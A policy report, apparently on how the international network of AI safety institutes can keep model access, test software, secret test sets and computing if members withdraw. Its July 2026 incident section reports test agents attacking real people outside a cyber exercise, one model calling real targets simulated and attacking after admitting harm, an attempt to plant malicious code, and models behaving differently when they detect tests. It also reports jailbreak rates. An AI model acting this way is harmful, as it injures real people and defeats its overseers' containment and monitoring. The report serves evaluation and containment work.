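A third agreement in the same country barely helps, and a fifth adds almost no protection. Moving one agreement to a developer in another country helps far more. With one developer in each of two countries, and the same risks in both, the chance of losing both agreements is 14.5% squared, or 2.1%. That is less than half the risk of losing all five agreements in one country.

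The percentages are invented, but events in 2026 give little reason to think the real *q* is small. The US government restricted foreign access to leading models in June and asked for new restrictions in September. In between, it was reportedly approving the partner lists of two rival companies. The September hold ended within weeks, but Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 forty days before the reversal, so even a short interruption can cover the whole period in which a test could have influenced a release.

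Influenza surveillance and seismic monitoring rarely face this problem because no single government controls all the samples or stations, whereas most of the leading closed models come from a few American companies. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company, which probably explains why its models were part of a dispute about American permission.

Even the calculation above is too optimistic, because it treats the agreements as interchangeable. Early access to a French model is better than no access, but it teaches an institute nothing about a new American one. Each closed model has a single source, and adding a cloud provider or CAISI as a second route to it does not help when the same government has authority over both routes.

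### Remedies and how far each one reaches

An institute should seek agreements with developers outside the United States, such as Mistral in France, even if their models are less capable. If American access were put on hold, the institute would still have models to test, and its staff would keep their skills. These agreements can only help so much, because the supply of capable models is concentrated in the United States and a testing network can't change that.

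The European Commission can legally require developers of general-purpose AI models to give it access to them, and it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against these developers since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate a serious risk, and the Commission can require access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can restrict the model's sale in Europe.

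This is a much stronger position than AISI's, but it mainly concerns models already on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use, was therefore probably beyond the Commission's powers, although the Commission might argue that selling Fable 5.1 in Europe puts the shared underlying model on the market. If Washington forbade a company to comply, the Commission could fine the company or ban the product, but neither would give it access to the model.

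So far the EU has also relied on negotiation. The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the agency, ENISA, had begun testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. Anthropic had made the model available to approved partners in June, so ENISA's results came too late to affect the launch. ENISA had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earlier.

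Other governments may want similar powers. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, called for mandatory testing before a model's release and for assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the leaders of Canada, Australia and Singapore among the signatories. Counting the Commission, at least four of the Network's ten members support the call. The United States, Britain, France, Japan, China and India did not sign.

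The call can achieve only so much because nearly all the leading developers are based in countries that have not signed it. The signatories could still make testing a condition of sale in their markets, and a developer might find it hard to give up Germany, Canada and Australia together. That would discourage companies from refusing. It would help less if the United States ordered a company to refuse, because the company would have to choose which government to obey. A US law could guarantee testing but might give the results only to American agencies. Butcher also reports that President Trump prefers to let developers largely police themselves, although according to The Straits Times his AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents.

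**Testing on the developer's servers.** A developer can keep the model on its own computers and let the institute send questions to it. The tester can't leak the model because it never holds a copy. But a government can still cut off the institute's access, since the developer can end the session at any time. The June restrictions applied to foreign users wherever the computers were, and sending British staff to San Francisco would not have got around them.

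**An agreed review period** is the most promising remedy, because the government that can cut off access would be a party to it. Washington's stated aim was to secure American systems first, which requires a head start, not a permanent ban. The two governments could agree in advance how long the head start lasts.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 30 days, the American review takes 20 days, and AISI needs 15. If AISI has to wait for the American review to end, it finishes on day 35, five days after customers get the model. If the American government instead gets a ten-day head start, AISI finishes on day 25, and the developer has five days to respond. AISI should receive the model automatically on day ten unless the American government extends the head start in writing. The UN's panel on North Korea ended because it needed a vote to continue. If the head start lasted until the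 American government approved its end, that government could similarly block AISI's access by doing nothing.

Washington would have to see some benefit in this. AISI's results are one plausible benefit, since a second team finds faults that the first missed, and those faults would also threaten American systems. Lobbying alone got the White House to give up its September request, so a written timetable seems possible. The timetable would not bind a later president who wanted to drop it.

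**Public interfaces and open-weight models.** An institute that loses early access can still test a model on the day customers get it. For most models this is a delay of days or weeks, but the institute may be unable to test the most dangerous ones at all, because developers now restrict those to vetted organisations even after launch. The public version also shows only part of what the model can do. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model and attributes any gap in their scores to Fable's safeguards. The two scored almost the same on a test of scientific research, 74.6% and 75.3%, but a test of Fable's ability to attack computers would largely measure how well the safeguards work.

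Open-weight models reach the same abilities months later. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An institute without early access could prepare its tests on an open-weight model and run them on a new closed model as soon as it is released. It could also warn its government when an ability previously limited to closed models becomes available in a model anyone can download, although it could not have warned anyone about Mythos 5.1 before 1 September.

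If the International Network could pursue only two of these remedies, the best pair would be an agreed review period and a standing fallback on open-weight models. The review period could restore access to the models that matter most, and no government can easily take away the open-weight fallback.

### Objections to wider access

Some people who take AI risks seriously prefer fewer testers, because each additional institute is another place from which a spy could steal something valuable. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told The Guardian that the AI companies themselves lack the security to keep a hostile state from stealing their models. That could be a reason to share less, but it also means that a thief may not need to go through an institute. An institute that only sends questions to the developer's servers has no model to lose, though it does need to guard its record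 of the model's weaknesses.

Testing can itself cause harm. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in ten of its 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Investigators found no real-world damage, because a person rejected the malicious code. The episode is a good argument for strict rules on how institutes contain their tests, but a weaker one for excluding the institutes, since Anthropic acknowledged that the model's behaviour had contributed, and without the tests it might have learned of that behaviour later and in a worse way.

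Companies object that outside testing delays releases and exposes trade secrets. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that a company may stop supplying information if an institute shares it too widely, and that an institute without legal powers cannot prevent this. If Network members demand to see more of AISI's results, companies may therefore give AISI less information, leaving it with fewer results to share.

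The American security argument also has some merit. A model that finds software flaws gives an advantage to whoever gets it first, and a government may reasonably want to repair its own systems before others can attack them. But Britain is a close ally that runs much of the same software, and a head start of a week or two would serve that purpose almost as well as an open-ended hold.

### What to pass to other institutes

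Only Britain and the United States have regularly tested leading closed models before release, so the other members depend on what those two share. Thurnherr proposes a way to decide what to share. It sorts each kind of information that would be useful to the Network into three groups, based on whether it could contain a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones.

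| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Early research results, detailed test methods, forecasts of future abilities, results on a model after its release |
| Do not share with the whole Network | Results on a model before its release, access to the model itself, trade secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

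Thurnherr acknowledges that an institute might still share items from the last group with a few trusted allies. The proposal makes sense if every member stays in the network. It dates from 2025, focuses on what serves the British and American institutes, and mentions withdrawal only as something that might make the advice out of date.

Planning for withdrawal changes two of the answers. If only AISI knows how to run its detailed cyber tests, those tests end when AISI does. It should give the full method to at least one other member that can keep it secure, even though a leak could help attackers. Thurnherr's own list of risks supports some duplication, because institutes that share all their work without repeating any of it may all make the same mistake.

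The other change would let an institute warn the others before release that it has found a serious problem, because withholding everything until release fails the test of timeliness. The warning would name the type of risk and its severity but not the method. That is enough for a government to question the developer or alert the operators of its power grid. Companies may dislike even this much disclosure, so the access agreement needs to provide for it from the start.

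### Clauses for an access agreement

The agreement can be short. The numbers below are starting points for negotiation.

1. **Parties.** The developer and the institute sign. The developer's home government names, in an annex, the one office that may ask for a delay.
2. **Supply and notice.** The developer supplies each new leading model at least 30 days before release, including a version with reduced safeguards. "Release" includes supplying it to a limited group of customers. If a government asks the developer to hold a model back, the developer tells the institute within two working days unless the law forbids it. Either side may end the agreement on 90 days' notice.
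3. **Tests under way.** If the agreement ends or a hold begins, the institute may finish tests on any model it has already received, for up to 30 days.
4. **Results.** The institute keeps its records permanently. It may publish a summary once the model is released, or 60 days after the test if release is delayed. The developer has ten working days to point out trade secrets and dangerous details, which the institute removes, but it cannot veto the conclusions.
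5. **Security.** Only named staff may use the model. The institute reports any leak or unintended action within 24 hours. The developer may pause the test concerned until the institute has fixed the fault, but not the whole programme.
6. **Other institutes.** The institute may pass on its methods at once to members that meet its security rules, a short warning before release, and its results after release.

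In the annex on the home government, the government names one office as the developer's contact. In 2026, CAISI was supposed to be the industry's main contact, but the request to hold models back came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. With one office named, a developer that hears from another can ask whether the request has the government's authority.

Without a definition of release, a company could give a model to a hundred customers, call this a preview and owe the institute nothing. The rule on pausing individual tests would let a developer respond to an incident like the one with Mythos 5 without ending all of the institute's access. Confidentiality duties should continue after the agreement ends, as with the exit terms for members.

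### Which clauses a government could override

A government request to a company, such as the White House's in September, affects a contract very differently from a binding order, such as the export restrictions in June.

| Clause | After an informal request | After a binding order |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of new models | Developer still owes the model | Order prevails |
| Notice of a hold | Clause holds | Clause holds unless the order is secret |
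| Tests under way | Clause holds | Order prevails if the model runs on the developer's servers |
| Keeping and publishing results | Clause holds | Clause mostly holds, because the institute has the records |
| Security duties | Clause holds | Clause holds |
| Passing results to others | Clause holds | General findings can go out, but export rules may cover technical details |

The middle column describes the law, not how companies behave. A developer that needs the US government's approval for its partner list will probably agree to an informal request, whatever it has promised a foreign institute, and AISI is unlikely to sue. Still, a contract gives the developer a respectable reason to refuse, because it must supply the model unless the government formally orders otherwise. The government must then decide whether it has the legal authority to issue that order and is willing to defend it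 in public. Under a voluntary understanding, it does not face that decision.

American export rules can still apply to controlled technology after it leaves the country, so the last row is uncertain. The US government would find it hard to enforce them against an allied government's institute, but it could easily punish the developer by restricting sales to its other foreign customers. An institute should therefore keep its general findings separate from technical details that came from the company, so that an order covering the details doesn't hold up the findings.

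An institute with its own copy of the model could finish its tests despite any order. Developers have good reasons to refuse that, and an institute with AISI's record of containment problems would struggle to persuade them. Earlier and more frequent access is a more realistic request. Anthropic used to provide models at several stages of development, and an institute that tests each stage has recent results whenever access stops. If it gets access to a model only once, in the month before release, a forty-day hold can leave it with no results.

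## Keeping shared test software, test sets and computing usable

An institute can't make its own copy of an unreleased closed model, but it can copy the software that runs the tests, and the test questions if their author agrees. The software will still go out of date unless somebody maintains it, and secret questions lose their value if too many people see them. Each institute also needs a second supplier of computing, because it can't copy the hardware. Members have to keep their tests secure, because an accident at one institute can make developers and governments less willing to supply the others.

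### Inspect and Moonshot

Inspect, which UK AISI published in May 2024, is a framework for building and running tests of language models. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, describes three main parts: a dataset of prompts and target answers, a solver that puts the prompts to the model, and a scorer that marks the answers and combines the marks. Inspect also logs each run, so another tester can see how a model got its score. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, a companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests.

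Singapore's Moonshot combines benchmarks with red-teaming and is aimed more at businesses putting a model into a product. The AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority developed it with partners including the AI company DataRobot and the state investor Temasek, according to Singapore Law Watch.

The figures below come from UK AISI's public code listings *Inspect* and *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), and from a listing of the AI Verify Foundation's code.

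| | Inspect | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | AISI, through a British government account | AI Verify Foundation |
| Licence | MIT | Apache 2.0 |
| Copies that others have made on GitHub | 286 (2025) | 59 (February 2026) |
| Version | 0.3.271 (September 2026) | 0.7.6 (February 2026) |

Both licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the code if they keep the copyright and licence notices, so the other members could go on using their current versions if Britain or Singapore left.

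Inspect has the larger community. UK AISI reported just over 50 contributors in 2024, including other institutes and AI developers, and there are now more than 240. METR, an independent evaluation group, has built its own testing platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, replaced its in-house software with Inspect after a three-month trial. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, founded Meridian Labs, a company outside government. All of them have reason to keep Inspect working if AISI stops doing so.

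Fewer people could take over Inspect than its number of contributors suggests, though. Anyone can propose a fix, but only a maintainer can accept and publish it, and the software security company Socket lists two maintainers.

### What a copy of the software preserves

A copy of an open-source project comes with the code and the right to use it, but not with the maintainers' time and knowledge or the users who report faults. AI Singapore, a national research programme, copied Moonshot so that people could query it in ordinary language. Its copy, *revised-moonshot*, has only four recorded changes and is based on version 0.7.3, so it lacks whatever the foundation added in the next three versions. That may not matter for an experiment, but an institute that relied on such a copy would need somebody to keep it up to date. For example, old test software may be unable to reach a developer's models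 after the developer changes how they receive questions.

Most people install Inspect by typing its name, and their computers fetch the latest version from a public index. Whoever controls the project's account on that index decides what code they get. If AISI closed without handing over the account, its successors would have to publish under a new name and persuade everyone to switch. The successors might also end up with two or three rival versions that score the same answer differently.

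AISI could prevent most of this now by giving someone at another institute the right to approve and publish changes. The members should also agree which copy they will all follow if Britain leaves. Moonshot needs the same arrangement, ideally with a maintainer outside Singapore.

A test needs more than a well-maintained copy of Inspect. AISI's playbook, released in 2026, divides the work into five layers, and Inspect is the first. An institute also needs a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit calls to developers' models, a platform with data and computing for its researchers, and enough computing to host the largest open-weight models. AISI describes all five layers but can link to open code for only some of them.

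### Who should hold the private questions

A model trained on a test's questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators that keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. AISI reports that the Canadian institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold test material on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

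Suppose three institutes share a set of 300 test questions. Having fewer copies makes the questions easier to keep secret, but if only one institute has them, the other two lose them when it leaves.

| Arrangement | Each institute holds | Lost if one leaves | Exposed if one leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy at each | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Split three ways, no spare copies | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Each question at two institutes | 200 | 0 | 200 |
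| Full copy at each, with 75 questions replaced every quarter | 300 | 0, but a third of the new questions stop coming | 300 at first, none after a year |

In the last row, each institute writes 25 new questions a quarter to replace old ones. This can't prevent a leak, but it limits how long a leak does harm. If one institute leaves, the other two write only 50 questions a quarter between them, so replacing the whole set takes 18 months instead of a year.

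Two copies are usually enough. If each institute has a chance *d* of leaving in a given year and a chance *r* of leaking, independently of the others, a question held by *k* institutes has these risks:

Chance that the network loses it = *dᵏ*

Chance that someone leaks it = 1 − (1 − *r*)*ᵏ*

For illustration, say each member holding a copy has an independent 10% chance of leaving and 5% chance of leaking it. Adding a second copy, held by another member, cuts the chance of losing every copy from 10% to 1% but raises the chance of a leak from 5% to 9.8%. A third cuts the chance of loss by only another 0.9 percentage points, to 0.1%, and raises the chance of a leak to 14.3%.

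These figures assume that a departing member keeps the questions secret. If it leaves on bad terms, the others may have to treat every question it held as exposed. Full copies, the best protection when a member leaves because of a budget cut, would then leave the others with no safe questions. The two-copy arrangement would leave 100 and the three-way split 200.

Encryption can avoid this conflict for questions that nobody is using yet. Each institute stores the whole set in encrypted form, and the members divide the key so that any two of them can rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. For example, if the key is 7, three institutes could each receive one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) on the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point isn't enough, because many lines pass through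 it. Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key. If one institute leaves or leaks its share, the others can still read all the questions, and nobody else can.

Encrypted storage protects a test question only until the institutes start using it. Testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers, so the developer could keep them and train on them. A contract can forbid this, but the institute would struggle to detect a breach. Secure environments may eventually solve the problem, since early trials suggest they can keep test data private during an evaluation.

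For most subjects, I would have two members hold each test question in use, keep an encrypted reserve at every participating institute, and replace about a quarter of the set every three months. Questions about biological or chemical weapons would be safer with one holder and an encrypted backup, because a leak could help an attacker as well as inflate a score.

### Who can switch off the computing

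The Network's first joint exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 GB. That fits on one ordinary hard drive, so any institute can afford to store them. Running the model at that precision is much harder. A typical server with eight H100 chips has only 640 GB of fast memory, so the institute would need at least two.

An institute can get this computing from a national machine, rent it from a commercial cloud, or use credits a developer gives it for running that developer's models. The speeds in this table are estimates because contracts differ.

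| Source | Who can cut it off | How fast | What the institute can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own country's machine | Its own government or the operator | Usually months, through a budget or a change of priorities | Rent from a cloud |
| Another member's machine | The host government or the operator | The same day, by closing the account | Move to a cloud or another host |
| Commercial cloud | The provider, or a government with authority over it | Days in a dispute, hours after a legal order | Move to another provider, if it has its own copy of the files |
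| Developer credits | The developer or its government | At once | Test open-weight models on other computing |

Developer credits are the weakest basis for a network. They are useless if the developer is not allowed to supply the model, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026. They also let the developer influence how much testing an institute can do. Credits are a useful supplement for testing a particular closed model, but the institute's ordinary work should not depend on them.

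A national machine is the safest choice for the country that owns it, but not for a guest such as Kenya, whose tasks ran on Singapore's platform. A host should promise guests 90 days' notice and let them export their records at any time. A guest should also have a small cloud account, preferably with a provider from a third country, and move one test there each year to check that it works.

The members could instead build a joint computing centre. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, discuss an international research cluster that would pool costs, as the physics laboratory CERN does, and might build trust because everyone could check how it worked. But the country that hosted it could switch off everyone's tests. For ten institutes that mostly need bursts of computing for particular exercises, several smaller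 suppliers are safer and probably cheaper.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Agents in a simulated hacking exercise had acted against real people and organisations outside it, in the episode that later complicated AISI's relations with Anthropic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started on 25 July and gone unnoticed for up to three days.

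AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they got online without breaking out of their container. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It did not monitor the agents in real time, and its instructions did not forbid them to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the intended limits. This is only part of the explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

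AISI then investigated why Mythos 5, which had taken most of the actions, behaved this way. In the original run, the model had said that the real people it was targeting were simulated characters. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools so that nothing the model did could reach the internet. They started from a summary of the model's work just before the attack, added evidence that the target was a real person, and let the model continue.

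With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, if asked separately, that an attack would harm someone real. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They concluded that the evidence supported "motivated reasoning", in which a model wrongly persuades itself that its approach is acceptable. Five of the six other models also often attacked after acknowledging the harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

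These were simulations built around one incident, so the percentages don't predict how often models will misbehave elsewhere. Still, testers at every institute in the Network can't rely on a model's good answers about what is off limits, so they have to make the forbidden action impossible or stop it in time. In September, UK AISI also reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

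### How one institute's accident affects the others

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, including AISI's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that the evaluations had resumed under new conditions for every outside tester. A network with more testers therefore has more backups, but also more places where an accident could interrupt everyone's access.

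The incident gives a government an argument for restricting foreign tests. A British institute switched off an American company's safeguards, and the model then misused GitHub, an American platform. A minister who wants to keep models in the country can cite this as a security failure without questioning Britain's loyalty as an ally.

There is no public evidence that this argument motivated the White House's request in September, and the official Stan quotes did not mention the incident. The timing suggests a link, but the US government had already restricted foreign access in June, before the incident.

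The argument also applies to domestic testers. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three other cases, after a third party mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI disclosed that a private testing company, Irregular, had reported another incident involving its models on 29 July. If security is the concern, the same rules should apply to every tester, whatever its nationality. OpenAI said it looked forward to continuing its work with AISI.

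Anthropic's testing conditions are a good starting point for a common standard. Cyber tests have no internet access by default, and testers check the container before each evaluation, partly by asking the model to find a way out under close supervision. They also confirm that the task can be solved, since models tend to look for forbidden routes when it can't. The prompt lists the targets and actions that are off limits, and a monitor can end the run if the model ignores these limits.

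The Network could make access depend on meeting such a standard. Anyone may use the public software, but an institute should have to show that it can store secret questions safely before it receives them. Staff from another member should inspect an institute's containment before it tests a model that lacks safeguards. They should repeat the inspection each year, because AISI's mistake was to keep a rule that had suited weaker models.

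Strict rules could shut out the smaller institutes, which would be a serious problem because the network depends on Kenya and Canada for languages. Under AISI's agreement with Anthropic, a few researchers at each organisation could read the complete records of the incident, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. A similar arrangement could let Kenyan staff check a model's answers in Kiswahili without needing the means to host a dangerous model.

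### Why rivals find shared infrastructure harder

Security rules depend on members wanting to protect each other's systems. That may change if a partner leaves and becomes a competitor. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China. They judged cooperation on shared infrastructure and evaluations harder than on common protocols or research on verifying claims about AI, such as how much computing a developer used to train a model.

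They base this on four risks of joint work: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give someone an opportunity to do damage. A protocol mostly records what the parties already know, so it adds little to any of these risks. A shared computer is riskier, because a partner could use it to build something harmful or hide a backdoor in it. Joint tests may require access to unreleased models and the systems that run them. They can also reveal techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which a rival could use to improve its own.

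Verification has dangers too, because inspectors in a data centre might learn about its defences. The researchers don't advise rivals against all cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations. They think that general test software such as Inspect and Moonshot probably reveals nothing sensitive, and that rivals could safely test models for false or biased content.

Open software can still spread a backdoor. If someone slipped malicious code into Inspect, as Mythos 5 tried to do with another public project, every institute that installed the update could be affected. At least two institutes should review each new version before the rest install it, and all of them should keep the previous version in case the new one is unsafe.

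The Network's recent move from joint tests to written guidance fits this analysis, because guidance is easier to continue when trust declines. But guidance can't replace secret test sets or computing. The members should put software, test sets and computing under separate agreements, so that a government that no longer wants to share its computing can still help maintain Inspect.

Tools for containing and monitoring models should be shared most widely. Bucknall and colleagues think joint work on evaluating such controls avoids some of the risks of testing the models themselves. They also note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, because both sides gained from avoiding an accident. An institute that leaves the Network should still get its containment software and security warnings, since a model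 that escapes during that institute's tests could attack anyone on the internet.

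## Keeping testing methods common

Two institutes can put the same questions to the same model with the same software and still get different scores, because each has to choose dozens of settings. Members that work together can compare those settings and find the cause. If they stopped cooperating, each would keep changing its methods alone, and within a year or two their scores might no longer be comparable.

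### Where the differences come from

The prompt is the most obvious source of variation. It may include worked examples, ask the model to reason step by step, or specify the form of the answer. Sampling settings control how the model picks each word. At a *temperature* near zero, it almost always picks the most likely word, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely words more often. Even at zero, scores can vary a little between runs because of how servers batch requests. A cloud company may also run a compressed copy of an open-weight model that performs worse than the original.

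An agent's score also depends on its tools, how much text it may produce before the test ends, and the number of attempts. If a model solves a task in 30% of attempts, its average over ten attempts will be about 30%, but its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The average is the better measure of reliability, but the chance of at least one success is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

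Then someone has to mark the answers. A simple program can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. A language model acting as judge handles free text better but makes mistakes of its own.

### The pilot of November 2024

The first joint exercise ran into several of these problems. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Llama 3.1 405B two well-known English tests, GSM8K and SQuAD2.0. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer.

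| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams shared their code and logs and found that the scores differed because their programs extracted the final answer differently and they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score almost matched the American one.

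The gap on SQuAD2.0 was larger, at 9.4 points between Britain and the United States. The institutes had chosen different prompts to see how much the prompt affected the score, and the Americans had spent extra time improving theirs. Nobody had made a mistake.

The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

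### The multilingual and cybersecurity tests of early 2025

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the next exercise, which concentrated on language. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then checked it.

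Humans judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japan's own run, attempts to slip in a hostile instruction succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% and 23% of the time.

The judge's verdicts differed from the human reviewers' in more than 5% of cases in six languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. On one set of 400 Japanese answers, reviewers found 81 unacceptable, and the judge caught only 41 of them. In a French test, a model was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The judge passed a reply in which the model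 said that it couldn't reveal the password but that the password was not "Delta012".

Local knowledge also changed the verdicts. In one Cantonese prompt, a request to copy T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was classed as misuse, but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes how Britain ran the cybersecurity strand. The strand tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and on a much larger French set that produced about 130,000 samples. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The testers fixed the temperature at one and gave the model ten attempts of up to 100 messages each. After the problems in the pilot, they also agreed on the prompts before starting, which shortened the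 review.

### The agent tests of July 2025

Agents proved harder to test than chatbots. The full evaluation report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), covers tests of a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one, each on 156 tasks per language involving fraud and leaks of private information. The larger model behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in 23%. Each result comes from a single run.

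Automatic marking was generally weakest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One judging model did better overall, disagreeing with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, compared with 23% to 41% for the other. Some errors had little to do with language. Both judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless, and some agents were passed after they had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question.

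An institute can't correct for the judges' leniency by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Both judges were stricter than the reviewers in Mandarin, so a single correction would make some scores less accurate. An institute also can't assume that a judge that works for chat will work for agents. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with disagreement above 5% in February but was among the worst three in July, though the judges and tasks had also changed.

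In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on the 79 tasks of another benchmark, Intercode. They started from the same settings and then changed one setting at a time.

| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | The largest effect: the better model scored about 68% on Intercode and 11% on Cybench |
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | One model's average Intercode score fell by 39%, while the other's hardly changed |
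| Prompt | Averages fell by up to six points on Intercode, but a statistical model of all the runs found no clear effect |
| Tools | Agents found workarounds when they lost a tool, though they used far more text |
| Text limit, doubled | Almost no gain |
| Attempts | Uncertainty fell for the first five and then levelled off |

The model that still performed well at high temperatures had other settings that restricted it to likely words, so an institute that published only the temperature would have left out part of the explanation. On about half of the Intercode tasks, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so a single attempt at each would not have reliably shown which tasks a model can do.

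Although the United States took no part, the testers still used CAISI's public version of Cybench.

### What the members have agreed in writing

The points of consensus the members published in February 2026 are broad. As UK AISI summarises them, evaluators should state a purpose before they start, publish enough for others to repeat the work, and set up the model to suit the purpose. They should check the quality of their results, describe each test separately and make the main findings easy to understand. They should also include an estimate of uncertainty in their results and consider different languages and cultures in their tests.

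The members left five questions open: whether every test needs a theory of how harm would occur, what to do first when resources are short, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as models. According to AISI, the French, Canadian and Singaporean institutes had each published an answer to one of these questions by July.

Two institutes could follow all eight points and still report very different scores, as Britain and the United States did on SQuAD2.0. The July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is more specific. Its most useful rule is that evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but may adapt the prompt to each model if they want to know the best it can do.

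The guidance recommends dividing the questions so that evaluators don't tune a prompt to the same questions they report on. Evaluators use a handful for a first look, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. They should check any judging model against human verdicts on a representative sample. They should also keep the full logs and record the model version, hosting company, exact code version and every setting. The guidance warns that a model may cheat, for example by finding the answers online, or may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

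All this applies only to automatically marked tests of ability that use existing questions. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), an Australian government summary, the guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also does not explain how to build new tests or interpret results.

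These are large gaps. The whole July 2025 exercise was about agents, and AISI's most important work before a release involves attacking safeguards. If the members split now, they would have a common written method for the simpler tests but none for the ones governments worry about most. They could also agree on a score and still disagree about whether it meant the model was dangerous. The members plan to work on agents next.

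### If the United States stopped maintaining its document

The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated tests of language models. The guidance's main text mentions that document ten times. Seven of those mentions refer readers to it for more detail on topics including choosing benchmarks, getting a model's best performance, setting up the scoring and writing the code. The guidance also takes its three principles for designing a test from NIST: comparability, realism and control of costs.

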